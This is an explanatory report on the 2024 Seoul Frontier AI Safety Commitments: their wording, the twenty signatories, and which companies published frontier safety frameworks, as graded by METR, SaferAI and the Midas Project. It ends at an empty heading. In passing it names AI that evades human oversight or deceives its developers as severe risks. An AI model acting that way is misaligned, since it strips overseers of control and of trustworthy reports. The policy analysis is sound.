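# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 and whether companies kept them

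## What the companies promised in Seoul and who signed

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, often called the Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises that sixteen AI companies made on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit in South Korea. Four more companies joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it would assess severe risks from its most advanced models and keep those risks within limits. The deadline was the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The signatories also made a halt commitment, promising not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could bring its risks below a level they themselves had declared intolerable.

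The UK and South Korean governments, which co-hosted the summit, obtained and announced these promises. The promises were not legally binding, so any judgement on whether a company kept them has to start from their wording.

### Bletchley and the first frameworks

The series of summits began at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, where leaders of 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the declaration called on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing. Fortune (2024) found no tangible commitment on regulation in it. Several companies also agreed at Bletchley to give the UK's AI Safety Institute, a new government testing body, access to their models before release. By late April 2024, the month before the Seoul summit, three of the four major developers had yet to do so,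 according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly in *AI Seoul Summit*.

Three companies already had safety frameworks by then: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They are listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The earliest dated from September 2023. These documents inspired the Seoul text, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, and the commitments were in effect a request for the rest of the industry to produce something similar.

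The hosts, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, chaired a virtual session for leaders on the first day. Their technology ministers, Lee Jong-Ho and Michelle Donelan, chaired a meeting of ministers on the second.

### The framework and the list of practices

AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text sets one duty with a deadline, lists current best practices, and groups eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes.

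The commitment with a deadline comes first. The companies undertake to develop and deploy frontier AI responsibly, and to demonstrate this "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the summit in France. The text defines neither a safety framework nor a severe risk. Only paragraph VIII indicates what the framework should contain, by mentioning in passing the safety framework "as described under I-VI". By that wording, the first six paragraphs in effect list the framework's contents.

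The UK government described the frameworks more plainly in its announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. They were to cover how a company would measure risks, when it would find a severe risk intolerable, and what it would do to keep risks below that point. Companies had to publish their frameworks "where they have not done so already". This phrase is not in the commitments, but it suggests that the hosts treated Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having met the deadline before it was set.

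Governments came closest to defining severe risks a day later, when 27 countries and the EU gave two examples in a ministerial statement: AI that meaningfully helps someone to acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight. They also promised to work on shared risk thresholds and discuss proposals at the Paris summit, according to the UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies' own deadline was the same summit, so they had to set their thresholds without waiting for the governments.

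The best practices carry no date. The signatories affirm that they will

- test models by red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses
- work toward sharing information
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws
- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly what their models can and cannot do
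- give priority to research on societal risks
- use frontier AI on the world's greatest challenges.

The White House had obtained promises on the same eight subjects in 2023, and the Seoul commitments added the framework. Nine of the sixteen Seoul companies had already made the White House promises, going by the dates in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

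### Thresholds and the halt commitment

Paragraphs I to V fall under the first outcome, that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks". Paragraph I commits them to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment. Paragraph III commits them to explaining how they will choose and apply mitigations, from changing a model's behaviour to securing its weights, and paragraph V to continued investment in all of this. Paragraphs II and IV are the most important.

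Paragraph II requires a company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, check whether a model has crossed one, and monitor how close it is. The rest of the paragraph uses "should" instead of "will". The company should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate, respect international agreements that its government has joined, explain how it arrived at each threshold, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A note at the end lets the company define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. The note also contains the text's only standard of quality: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A threshold too vague to assess would not meet that standard, even if the company published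 it on time.

Under Paragraph IV, each company must describe the process it will follow if a model's risks reach the threshold. That process must allow further development and deployment only if the company assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

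People described this promise differently from the start. The Associated Press, in *AI companies make fresh safety promise at Seoul summit*, wrote of companies having to "hit the kill switch". Donelan spoke of thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", which is narrower than the text, because a company that kept training a dangerous model in-house with inadequate mitigations would satisfy her version but break the written one. The "kill switch" suggests something more automatic than the companies agreed to, since each company decides where the threshold lies, whether a model has reached it and whether the mitigations are enough. A company that sets its thresholds high enough will never have to stop. The only guard against that is the explanations and examples in paragraph II, which are worded as "should".

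### Accountability and transparency

The second outcome consists only of paragraph VI, in which the signatories promise to adhere to paragraphs I to V, including by setting up internal governance, reviewing it continuously, and assigning "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". This matters a good deal for checking compliance, because a company that publishes an excellent framework and then ignores it has broken paragraph VI. However, the accountability is all internal. Outsiders can see whether a company has named someone responsible, but it is much harder for them to find out whether that person has sufficient resources.

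In Paragraph VII, under the third outcome, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they implement the preceding commitments, with a wide exception. A company may withhold information if publishing it would make risks worse, or would give away commercial secrets to an extent "disproportionate to the societal benefit", and the company itself decides what qualifies. It should still share the fuller information with trusted actors such as its home government. Computer Weekly highlighted the exception on the day of the announcement. If a company publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has done nothing or has shown its work privately to a government.

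In paragraph VIII the signatories promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders (governments, civil society, academics, the public) take part in assessing the risks of a company's models, the adequacy of its framework, and its adherence to that framework. A company could therefore comply by stating that no outsider takes part, but not by leaving the subject out.

### Where the wording leaves room

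The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs. It qualifies risk assessment before and during training, the use of evaluation results, the role of home governments in setting thresholds, and the sharing of confidential information. The commitment to assess risks before deployment has no such qualifier, so a company that released a frontier model without assessing it first would clearly breach it.

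A clause near the top allows the companies' approaches to "evolve in the future", provided that they give their reasons in public updates. The clause can be read in two ways, and a change made without a public explanation is a breach under both. On the narrower reading, a company may revise its thresholds or tests as the science changes. But because the clause refers to approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" to meeting the three outcomes, a company could argue that only the outcomes are fixed. It could then drop even the commitment to halt, in paragraph IV, if it explained why. The narrower reading seems more natural because paragraph IV is worded as a commitment.

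The largest gap in the commitments comes from their definition of frontier AI. They apply only to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Taken literally, this covers only the few most advanced models, and a signatory with weaker ones might argue that it has no obligations until it catches up. That argument works reasonably well for duties that attach to a particular model, such as assessing it before deployment. It works less well for the framework, which the listed organisations undertook to publish by a set date, regardless of what they had built by then. A company can also write a framework before it has a frontier model, and METR offers a sample for "pre-frontier" AI on its page *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

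The text names no monitor to settle such questions, sets no penalty, and gives no test for when a company has done what it promised. This vagueness carried over into what companies later wrote. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and found commitments too loose to determine whether companies had kept them. A pledge that six developers signed at the White House in September 2026 at least centres on independent audits, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

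### The signatories

Jackson (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, gave the home country of each of the original sixteen. The table adds the four that came later.

| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | On the UK government's list from 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.AI |
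| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

It is unclear when the last four companies agreed. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records only that "additional organisations" joined the list in the update of 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named the four that day but did not say when any of them had agreed, and the UK technology ministry did not answer its questions. AGORA's copy of the text, from 22 September 2024, still has sixteen names. On 28 January 2025 Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, still counted Zhipu as the only Chinese signatory, so the two Chinese companies among the four, MiniMax and 01.AI, probably agreed,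 or at least made it known, in the ten days before the update. The text sets no separate deadline for latecomers, so read literally it gave a company that joined on 7 February three days to publish.

Some strong developers, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, never signed. The organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, according to Singer, who doubted that lack of interest explained their absence. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments, with wording similar and sometimes identical to the Seoul text. The two texts resemble each other on red-teaming and transparency, but only the Seoul text centres on red lines and what a company does when it reaches them.

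### First reactions

The UK government published about twenty statements of support with its announcement. Beth Barnes, the founder and head of research at METR, welcomed agreement on "red lines". Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The companies' own statements differed in emphasis. OpenAI's Anna Makanju particularly welcomed the room to refine approaches as the science develops. The commitments focus on severe risks, but Aidan Gomez of Cohere listed misinformation, data security and bias among "the most pressing concerns" and wanted effort to go to the most likely problems.

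Several supporters saw the promise as a first step toward law. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitment to halt dangerous models and added that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, thought the promise laid a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation", and laws that draw on such frameworks did come later.

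Critics focused on the lack of enforcement. Joseph Thacker of the security company AppOmni told Jackson that there was no "mention of consequences". Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that companies were deciding for themselves what is safe, and wanted regulation with "some teeth". Geoffrey Cain of the Tech Integrity Project told The Washington Times (2024) that voluntary pledges would not solve a problem this large. The Center for AI Safety gave the fullest argument in *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, which granted that frameworks are useful as one layer of defence but argued that companies can violate them without serious repercussions and that the profit motive will weaken them. It concluded that only binding law would be enough.

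A reader replied beneath the newsletter that breaking a public promise has more serious consequences than this. The reader argued that the company looks untrustworthy to its own staff and to regulators, and that it may face claims for deceptive advertising if it used its safety practices to sell a product, or for misleading shareholders if it is listed. The reader added that teams and procedures are hard to dismantle once a large organisation has created them. The consequences of a breach depend on somebody noticing it, and the Seoul text did not make anyone responsible for checking. Freshfields, a law firm, also defended voluntary commitments in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), arguing that they have long been used to govern new technology. It thought it particularly significant that both American and Chinese companies had signed.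 When Computer Weekly asked the UK technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and gave no date.

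## Which signatories published a safety framework

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework and six had published nothing, according to METR, which keeps the fullest public list. METR listed the other two, IBM and Samsung, separately because each had published a document that METR did not count. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also counted twelve. Outsiders have had to keep these records because the Seoul text made nobody responsible for checking. No further framework seems to have come out by December 2026, though the evidence for 2026 is better for some companies than for others.

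An asterisk in the table marks the four companies that joined after the Seoul summit.

| Signatory | Home country | Framework | First published | Before the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Yes |
| Google | United States | Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind) | May 2024 | Yes |
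| Naver | South Korea | AI Safety Framework | 2024 | Yes |
| Magic* | United States | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 | Yes |
| Meta | United States | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Yes |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | Yes |
| Microsoft | United States | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | Yes |
| Amazon | United States | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | Probably |
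| Cohere | Canada | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | Unclear |
| NVIDIA* | United States | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Unclear |
| xAI | United States | Risk Management Framework | Draft February 2025, final version 20 August 2025 | At most a draft |
| IBM | United States | Summary of existing AI governance | By March 2025 | Disputed case |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | AI Safety Framework, for on-device AI | By March 2025 | Disputed case |
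| Inflection AI | United States | None found | – | No |
| Mistral AI | France | None found | – | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | None found | – | No |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | China | None found | – | No |
| MiniMax* | China | None found | – | No |
| 01.AI* | China | None found | – | No |

At least eight companies met the deadline. Five had published by the end of 2024, and Meta, G42 and Microsoft followed in the week before the summit. The other four frameworks are harder to date. METR covered all twelve in a March 2025 comparison, so none was published later than that month. For some, the best evidence of the exact day is the name of the file that the comparison links to. Amazon's file name is dated 9 February, the day before the summit, while Cohere's includes only the month and NVIDIA's has no date.

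Six of the twelve frameworks, counting xAI's draft, appeared in February 2025, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. Three others came out before the Seoul summit, so the deadline cannot explain them. Of the seventeen signatories that had no framework when the two governments announced the commitments, nine later published one.

### IBM, Samsung and the xAI draft

METR has become slightly more critical of IBM. Its March 2025 comparison left IBM and Samsung out of the twelve companies, but a footnote called their texts "similar documents" published in response to the Seoul commitments. By December, METR's list described IBM as having summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for managing severe risks.

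IBM published an account of how it already governs its AI, which doesn't focus on severe risks as the promised framework had to. In IBM's favor, it did respond to the promise publicly, and it called the result a safety and governance framework, a term the commitments don't define.

Samsung's document covers AI that runs on the user's own device, such as a phone. The company had promised to publish a framework for frontier AI, whether or not it had built any. Samsung could reasonably say that it wrote the framework its products needed, since models small enough to run on a device are unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

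METR's count includes Cohere, which is a borderline case. Cohere's framework focuses on risks to its business customers, such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, and METR found no capability threshold in it. A strict reader who excludes IBM for neglecting severe risks might also exclude Cohere.

It is unclear whether xAI met the commitment, because its first framework was a draft and may have been late. The draft described thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage risk. The commitments do not require a framework to be final, so a public draft that names risks and metrics is arguably enough. But signatories promised a policy they would follow, and a company that publishes a draft has not yet adopted one. The file that METR linked is dated 20 February 2025, more than a week after the summit closed, although xAI may have posted an earlier version in time.

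The final version followed on 20 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Its language was hardly firmer than the draft's, since it set out measures that xAI "may utilize", but it was no longer a draft, and METR dropped that word in its December 2025 edition. It is fairest to say that xAI published a framework about six months late, with a draft in the meantime.

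### How the choice of rule changes the count

These choices move the result by as much as fifteen percentage points among all twenty signatories, and by more among the original sixteen.

| Rule | All twenty signatories | Original sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| METR's list | 12 (60%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| METR's list plus IBM and Samsung | 14 (70%) | 12 (75%) |
| METR's list without xAI, whose text was a draft in early 2025 | 11 (55%) | 9 (56%) |

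Eight of the twenty signatories therefore failed to publish a framework, or six if the documents from IBM and Samsung count. The claim that "12 of 16" companies kept the promise is doubtful because it usually compares the twelve companies METR lists as having published with the sixteen that signed in May 2024, and two of those twelve, Magic and NVIDIA, were not among the sixteen. The figure is correct only if it excludes the companies that signed later and counts the documents from IBM and Samsung.

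The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, reached a much lower figure. It looked only at the original sixteen signatories and checked whether each had publicly fulfilled every component of the promise, not just whether it had published something. On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, it announced that ten had not, which leaves six (37.5%) that had. The ten included Meta, which had published a framework on time, so the figure reflects what the frameworks contained as well as whether companies published them.

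Most of the signatories that published a framework are American, whichever rule one uses to count them. METR's list includes frameworks from nine of the eleven American signatories and three of the nine from other countries.

### G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute

The two signatories from the United Arab Emirates, both based in Abu Dhabi, signed in May 2024 and had the same nine months to publish a framework. G42, a technology company, published one that names two kinds of dangerous ability to watch for, in biology and in cyberattacks. METR lists no framework from the other signatory, a research centre called the Technology Innovation Institute.

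SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in risk management, co-wrote G42's framework, according to SaferAI's founder, Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*. (Campos also co-wrote the study by Stelling and colleagues, which assesses G42's framework along with the others.) A signatory without its own specialists could therefore get help to write a framework in time, so lack of expertise is a weaker excuse for not having one. The institute does not appear to have given that excuse or any other. METR's December 2025 list is the latest evidence on its position.

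### The Chinese signatories and the commitments at home

None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework. However, all three were among the seventeen firms that signed a domestic pledge in December 2024, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The pledge lists them under their registered names, with 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu". If the pledge required the same things as the Seoul text, one could argue that the Chinese companies had met the Seoul commitments in substance.

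Its first commitment overlaps most with the Seoul commitments. Each company is to name a leader responsible for safety, set up a team to assess risks, define "realistic safety risk baselines" and manage risk throughout a system's life. The baselines are the closest match to the Seoul thresholds. Companies also commit to red-teaming and transparency, as they do in the Seoul text, and to protecting their data and infrastructure and researching the safety of newer systems such as AI agents and robots.

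For large models, however, the Chinese text gives priority to testing general reasoning and performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. It does not mention biological or chemical weapons. It sets no date for publishing anything, does not require a company to explain what it will do when a model crosses a baseline, and contains no halt commitment. Read generously, the first and fifth commitments together could require companies to publish something like a framework, since the fifth has them disclose their "safety and security governance measures". Even then, a company could comply fully with the Chinese text but break the Seoul commitments by leaving their most important part out of its framework.

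The order of events also counts against treating the Chinese commitments as a substitute for the Seoul ones. MiniMax and 01.AI had signed the Chinese commitments by December 2024, and they appeared on the Seoul list two months later. They would have had little reason to add a second promise with a stricter duty if they had thought the domestic one was enough.

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is the best documented of the three. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), with evidence up to 3 June, recorded that Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework. Z.ai confirmed this in the institute's survey by choosing "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The institute worded that option, so the "yet" is not a sign that Z.ai plans to publish one.

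Z.ai's other answers suggest that it has parts of a framework internally. It reported having a safety centre with more than ten technical staff, a written emergency plan with a threshold for triggering it, and the ability to withdraw a model worldwide within twelve hours. It also reported an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence under control, which it had not published because the field was developing rapidly and "many uncertainties" remained. That explanation concerns a different document, but it is the closest any of the six has come to giving a public reason for not publishing a framework. It would be a weak reason, since the Seoul text lets companies revise their approach as the science changes.

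The institute also found no framework at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, neither of which had signed in Seoul. Among the Chinese developers it examined, signing made no visible difference to whether a company published a framework. The institute attributed Z.ai's rating largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the company's own leadership on safety. It still ranked Z.ai fifth of nine companies overall, two places above xAI, which does have a framework.

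MiniMax says its M3 model of June 2026 beats GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability, and comes close to Anthropic's Opus 4.7. That makes it difficult for the company to argue, as it might once have, that its models are too far behind to count as frontier AI. MiniMax has published a "public summary" for M3, which AIAL's *Minimax M3* (2026) assessed that August, but the summary is not a safety framework. METR's list is the latest evidence on 01.AI.

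### Mistral and Inflection

Mistral, the only signatory from the European Union, also had no framework when the Future of Life Institute checked in 2026. Unlike Z.ai, it did not answer the institute's survey. The institute urged Mistral to publish a framework and complained that the company's leaders consistently played down the risks of frontier AI.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has spoken about safety without explaining why the company has not published a framework. In an interview reported in *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026), he accused some competitors of using the American safety debate to hide their own negligence. He thought companies needed systems to contain AI agents, and pointed out that Mistral gives its business customers tools to monitor theirs. Those tools may be useful, but the public cannot learn from them which risks Mistral itself would refuse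 to accept.

A week later Mistral launched its largest model, Mistral Large 4. Before releasing the weights, Mistral had cybersecurity specialists, selected partners and state authorities attack the model to find weaknesses, one of the practices on the Seoul list. It also advertised the model as one of the world's five best on an independent index of cybersecurity skill. Most published frameworks cover cyberattacks as a severe risk, so it is hard to argue that Mistral has nothing dangerous enough to need a framework. Mistral released the weights at the end of October 2026, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model, whatever Mistral later decides about its risks.

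Inflection AI is the only American signatory with no document on METR's list, and it has not publicly explained why.

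## Whether the published frameworks contain what was promised

Only six of the twelve published frameworks include a threshold for dangerous capabilities, a condition for halting deployment and a condition for halting development. Even in those six, the company usually decides for itself whether it must stop.

### Testing a framework against the Seoul text

Paragraphs II to IV of the commitments, on thresholds, mitigations and halting, come down to four questions that a reader can ask of any framework:

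- Does the company name a level of risk or capability that it would find intolerable without safeguards?
- Could an outsider who had the test results tell whether a model had reached that level?
- Does the company tie particular mitigations to that level?
- Does it promise to stop developing and deploying the model if the mitigations fall short?

Few frameworks make it easy for an outsider to tell whether a model has met a threshold. The commitments say only that it should be possible to assess a breach. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes a clearer standard from separate UK government guidance, under which several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold.

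Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one of the stronger texts. It sets thresholds called High and Critical for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to the excerpts METR published, a model reaches High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Two observers with OpenAI's internal data could easily disagree about what counts as "meaningful", and Pistillo noted the same complaint about a similar phrase in OpenAI's earlier version. One threshold for self-improvement is more exact. It describes AI that achieves an advance as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. The same observers could probably agree on whether that had happened.

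OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and even during development for one at Critical. It lists the individual measures only as "potential safeguards", as Stelling and colleagues point out in the 2026 version of their study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They also found that OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at Critical but says nothing about withdrawing a model already in use. OpenAI's leaders keep the final decision, "including accepting residual risks". OpenAI has most of what paragraphs II to IV require, though an outsider could check only some of its thresholds.

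Cohere's framework fails most of the test. It has no capability threshold and, according to METR, no condition for halting anything. Cohere does rate the likelihood and severity of harms, from Low to Very High, and Stelling and colleagues thought its method of ranking risks the clearest of the twelve. But a ranking doesn't commit Cohere to stopping at any particular point. The company lists safeguards, such as refusing harmful requests and monitoring what its models produce, but doesn't specify which apply at which level of capability. It leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers the studies on them "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". That criticism may be fair, but the commitments asked companies to name the point at which a risk would become intolerable, and they could do that even for a risk they thought unlikely.

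### METR's comparison of the twelve

In December 2025, METR checked all twelve frameworks for a set of common elements. The table shows the three elements most relevant to the thresholds and the halt commitment.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Frameworks that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Condition for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
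| Condition for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all three. These six are half of the companies that published a framework and 30% of the twenty signatories. Mitigations are much more common. All twelve companies describe safeguards for models in use, and all but Naver describe how they will protect model weights.

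A missing capability threshold is not always a breach, because the Seoul text also lets companies define thresholds by estimates of risk. NVIDIA, for example, calculates risk as likelihood times severity times "observability", and could argue that a high enough result serves as its threshold. A missing halt condition is harder to excuse, because Paragraph IV covers both development and deployment. Amazon and xAI met only half of it, since they promised to hold back a release but not to stop development. Magic and NVIDIA promised only to stop development, so they could still sell access to the existing version of a dangerous model.

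METR recorded whether an element was present, not how firmly the company had promised it. It credited xAI with a condition for halting deployment, but xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". METR also used the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, so the count of six is as of the end of 2025.

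*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) addresses the risks of models whose weights anyone can download. Three of its eight contributors work at Z.ai, one of the Chinese signatories, and the other five at Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. No Chinese signatory has come closer to publishing a framework. But the commitments require a company to set out what it will do with its own models, so this framework would satisfy them only if Z.ai adopted it as company policy.

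### The Midas Project's grades

In February 2025, the Midas Project found that ten of the original sixteen signatories had failed some component of the promise. In its Seoul Commitment Tracker, it also gave six companies an F and Anthropic the best grade, a B-. It found the thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, but gave several companies credit for addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that deceives its developers.

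Six of the original sixteen companies are missing from METR's list of published frameworks. If all six were among the ten that failed, the other four had published a framework and still failed. Meta and xAI were two of those four.

The grades are one small organisation's judgement. Its executive director, Tyler Johnston, called the tracker one opinionated take and advised people not to take the grades too seriously.

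### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI produced the most detailed assessment of the texts. They scored each framework on 65 criteria and published their reasoning for all 780 scores. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for a moderate treatment with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

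The criteria fall into four dimensions, which count equally towards the overall score. Anthropic, for example, scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing and evaluating them, 41% for treating (mitigating) them and 49% for governance. Its overall score is the average of these, 34%.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
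| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
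| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| *Median* | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| *Best of all twelve combined* | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

The bottom row shows what a company would score if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had published on each criterion. That score is 51%, almost three times the median, which suggests that most companies could have promised much more by using provisions that others had already published.

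The exception is analysis and evaluation, where even the best provisions combined reach only 28%. This dimension covers how much risk a company will accept, where it sets its thresholds and whether it will halt, so it is the closest match to paragraphs II and IV. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for this may not exist yet, whereas companies could borrow good governance practices from banking or aviation. The lack of methods partly excuses vague thresholds, but it is a weaker excuse for a vague commitment to halt, because a company can write "will" instead of "may" without new science.

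Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as the largest acceptable share of successful jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). OpenAI, xAI and, to some extent, Magic put figures on the harm they want to prevent. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, while xAI's figures for misuse are more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But no company indicates how likely such harm would have to be before it became intolerable, so an outsider could not tell from OpenAI's definition whether the company would accept a model with a one in a thousand chance of killing thousands of people.

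Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each scored 50% for their promise to halt, and the other eight companies scored 25% or less. Those eight include Google DeepMind, G42 and Microsoft, which METR credits with conditions for halting both development and deployment. Only Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI scored 50% and also had frameworks that covered both kinds of halt. But Anthropic used weaker language about deployment than about training, and Meta's promise applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

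Some of the best provisions come from companies that are not leading developers. Naver promises to evaluate its models every three months, or whenever performance has increased sixfold, and G42 promises annual external audits. A company other than Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI scored highest on 24 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers may have something to learn from the others, or that companies with weaker models may be able to promise more because they face less pressure to carry out their promises.

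### Promises with conditions attached

Some companies wrote conditions into their frameworks from the start. Google published a new version of its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. In it, Google described certain mitigations as "recommendations for the industry collectively" and wrote that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". In its framework from the same month, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against hacking and theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

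Johnston objected to both. Johnston argued that the phrase "commercially practicable" turns the promise into a statement that Meta will act when it is in Meta's interest, and that with such a disclaimer a company could safely promise million-dollar cheques to anyone who asked. Johnston also asked, somewhat sarcastically, whether the Seoul commitments let companies abandon their promises if others were doing worse, which they do not. Johnston saw some good in companies stating their intentions publicly, and thought it might help to turn them into rules later, but did not consider the result a commitment.

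The argument for Google's condition is that one company's caution may achieve little on its own. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models and only one protects its weights well. A thief will steal the other company's weights, and the careful company's security will hardly reduce the danger to the public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors continue with weaker safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic justified rewriting its policy in 2026 on similar grounds, arguing that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do and that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

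Stelling and colleagues warn that if each company measures itself against the others, one company that lowers its standards lowers the baseline for all of them. Under Meta's threshold, for example, once a competitor's model can help someone carry out an attack, Meta's model no longer "uniquely" enables that attack, and Meta could release it however dangerous it was. The version of Anthropic's policy that they scored had a related clause, under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor had built an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection.

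Concern about competitors is a good reason for companies to make their promises together. Sixteen did so in Seoul, but this did not fully solve the problem because several strong developers never signed. Google's condition gave it an exception for competitors' actions that paragraph IV of the Seoul text does not contain. Meta's condition reasonably limits its promise to security that is technically feasible, since no company can promise more. But it also unreasonably makes an exception for adequate security that is feasible but too expensive. In that case, the Seoul text requires the company not to develop or deploy the model.

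### Why the rankings disagree

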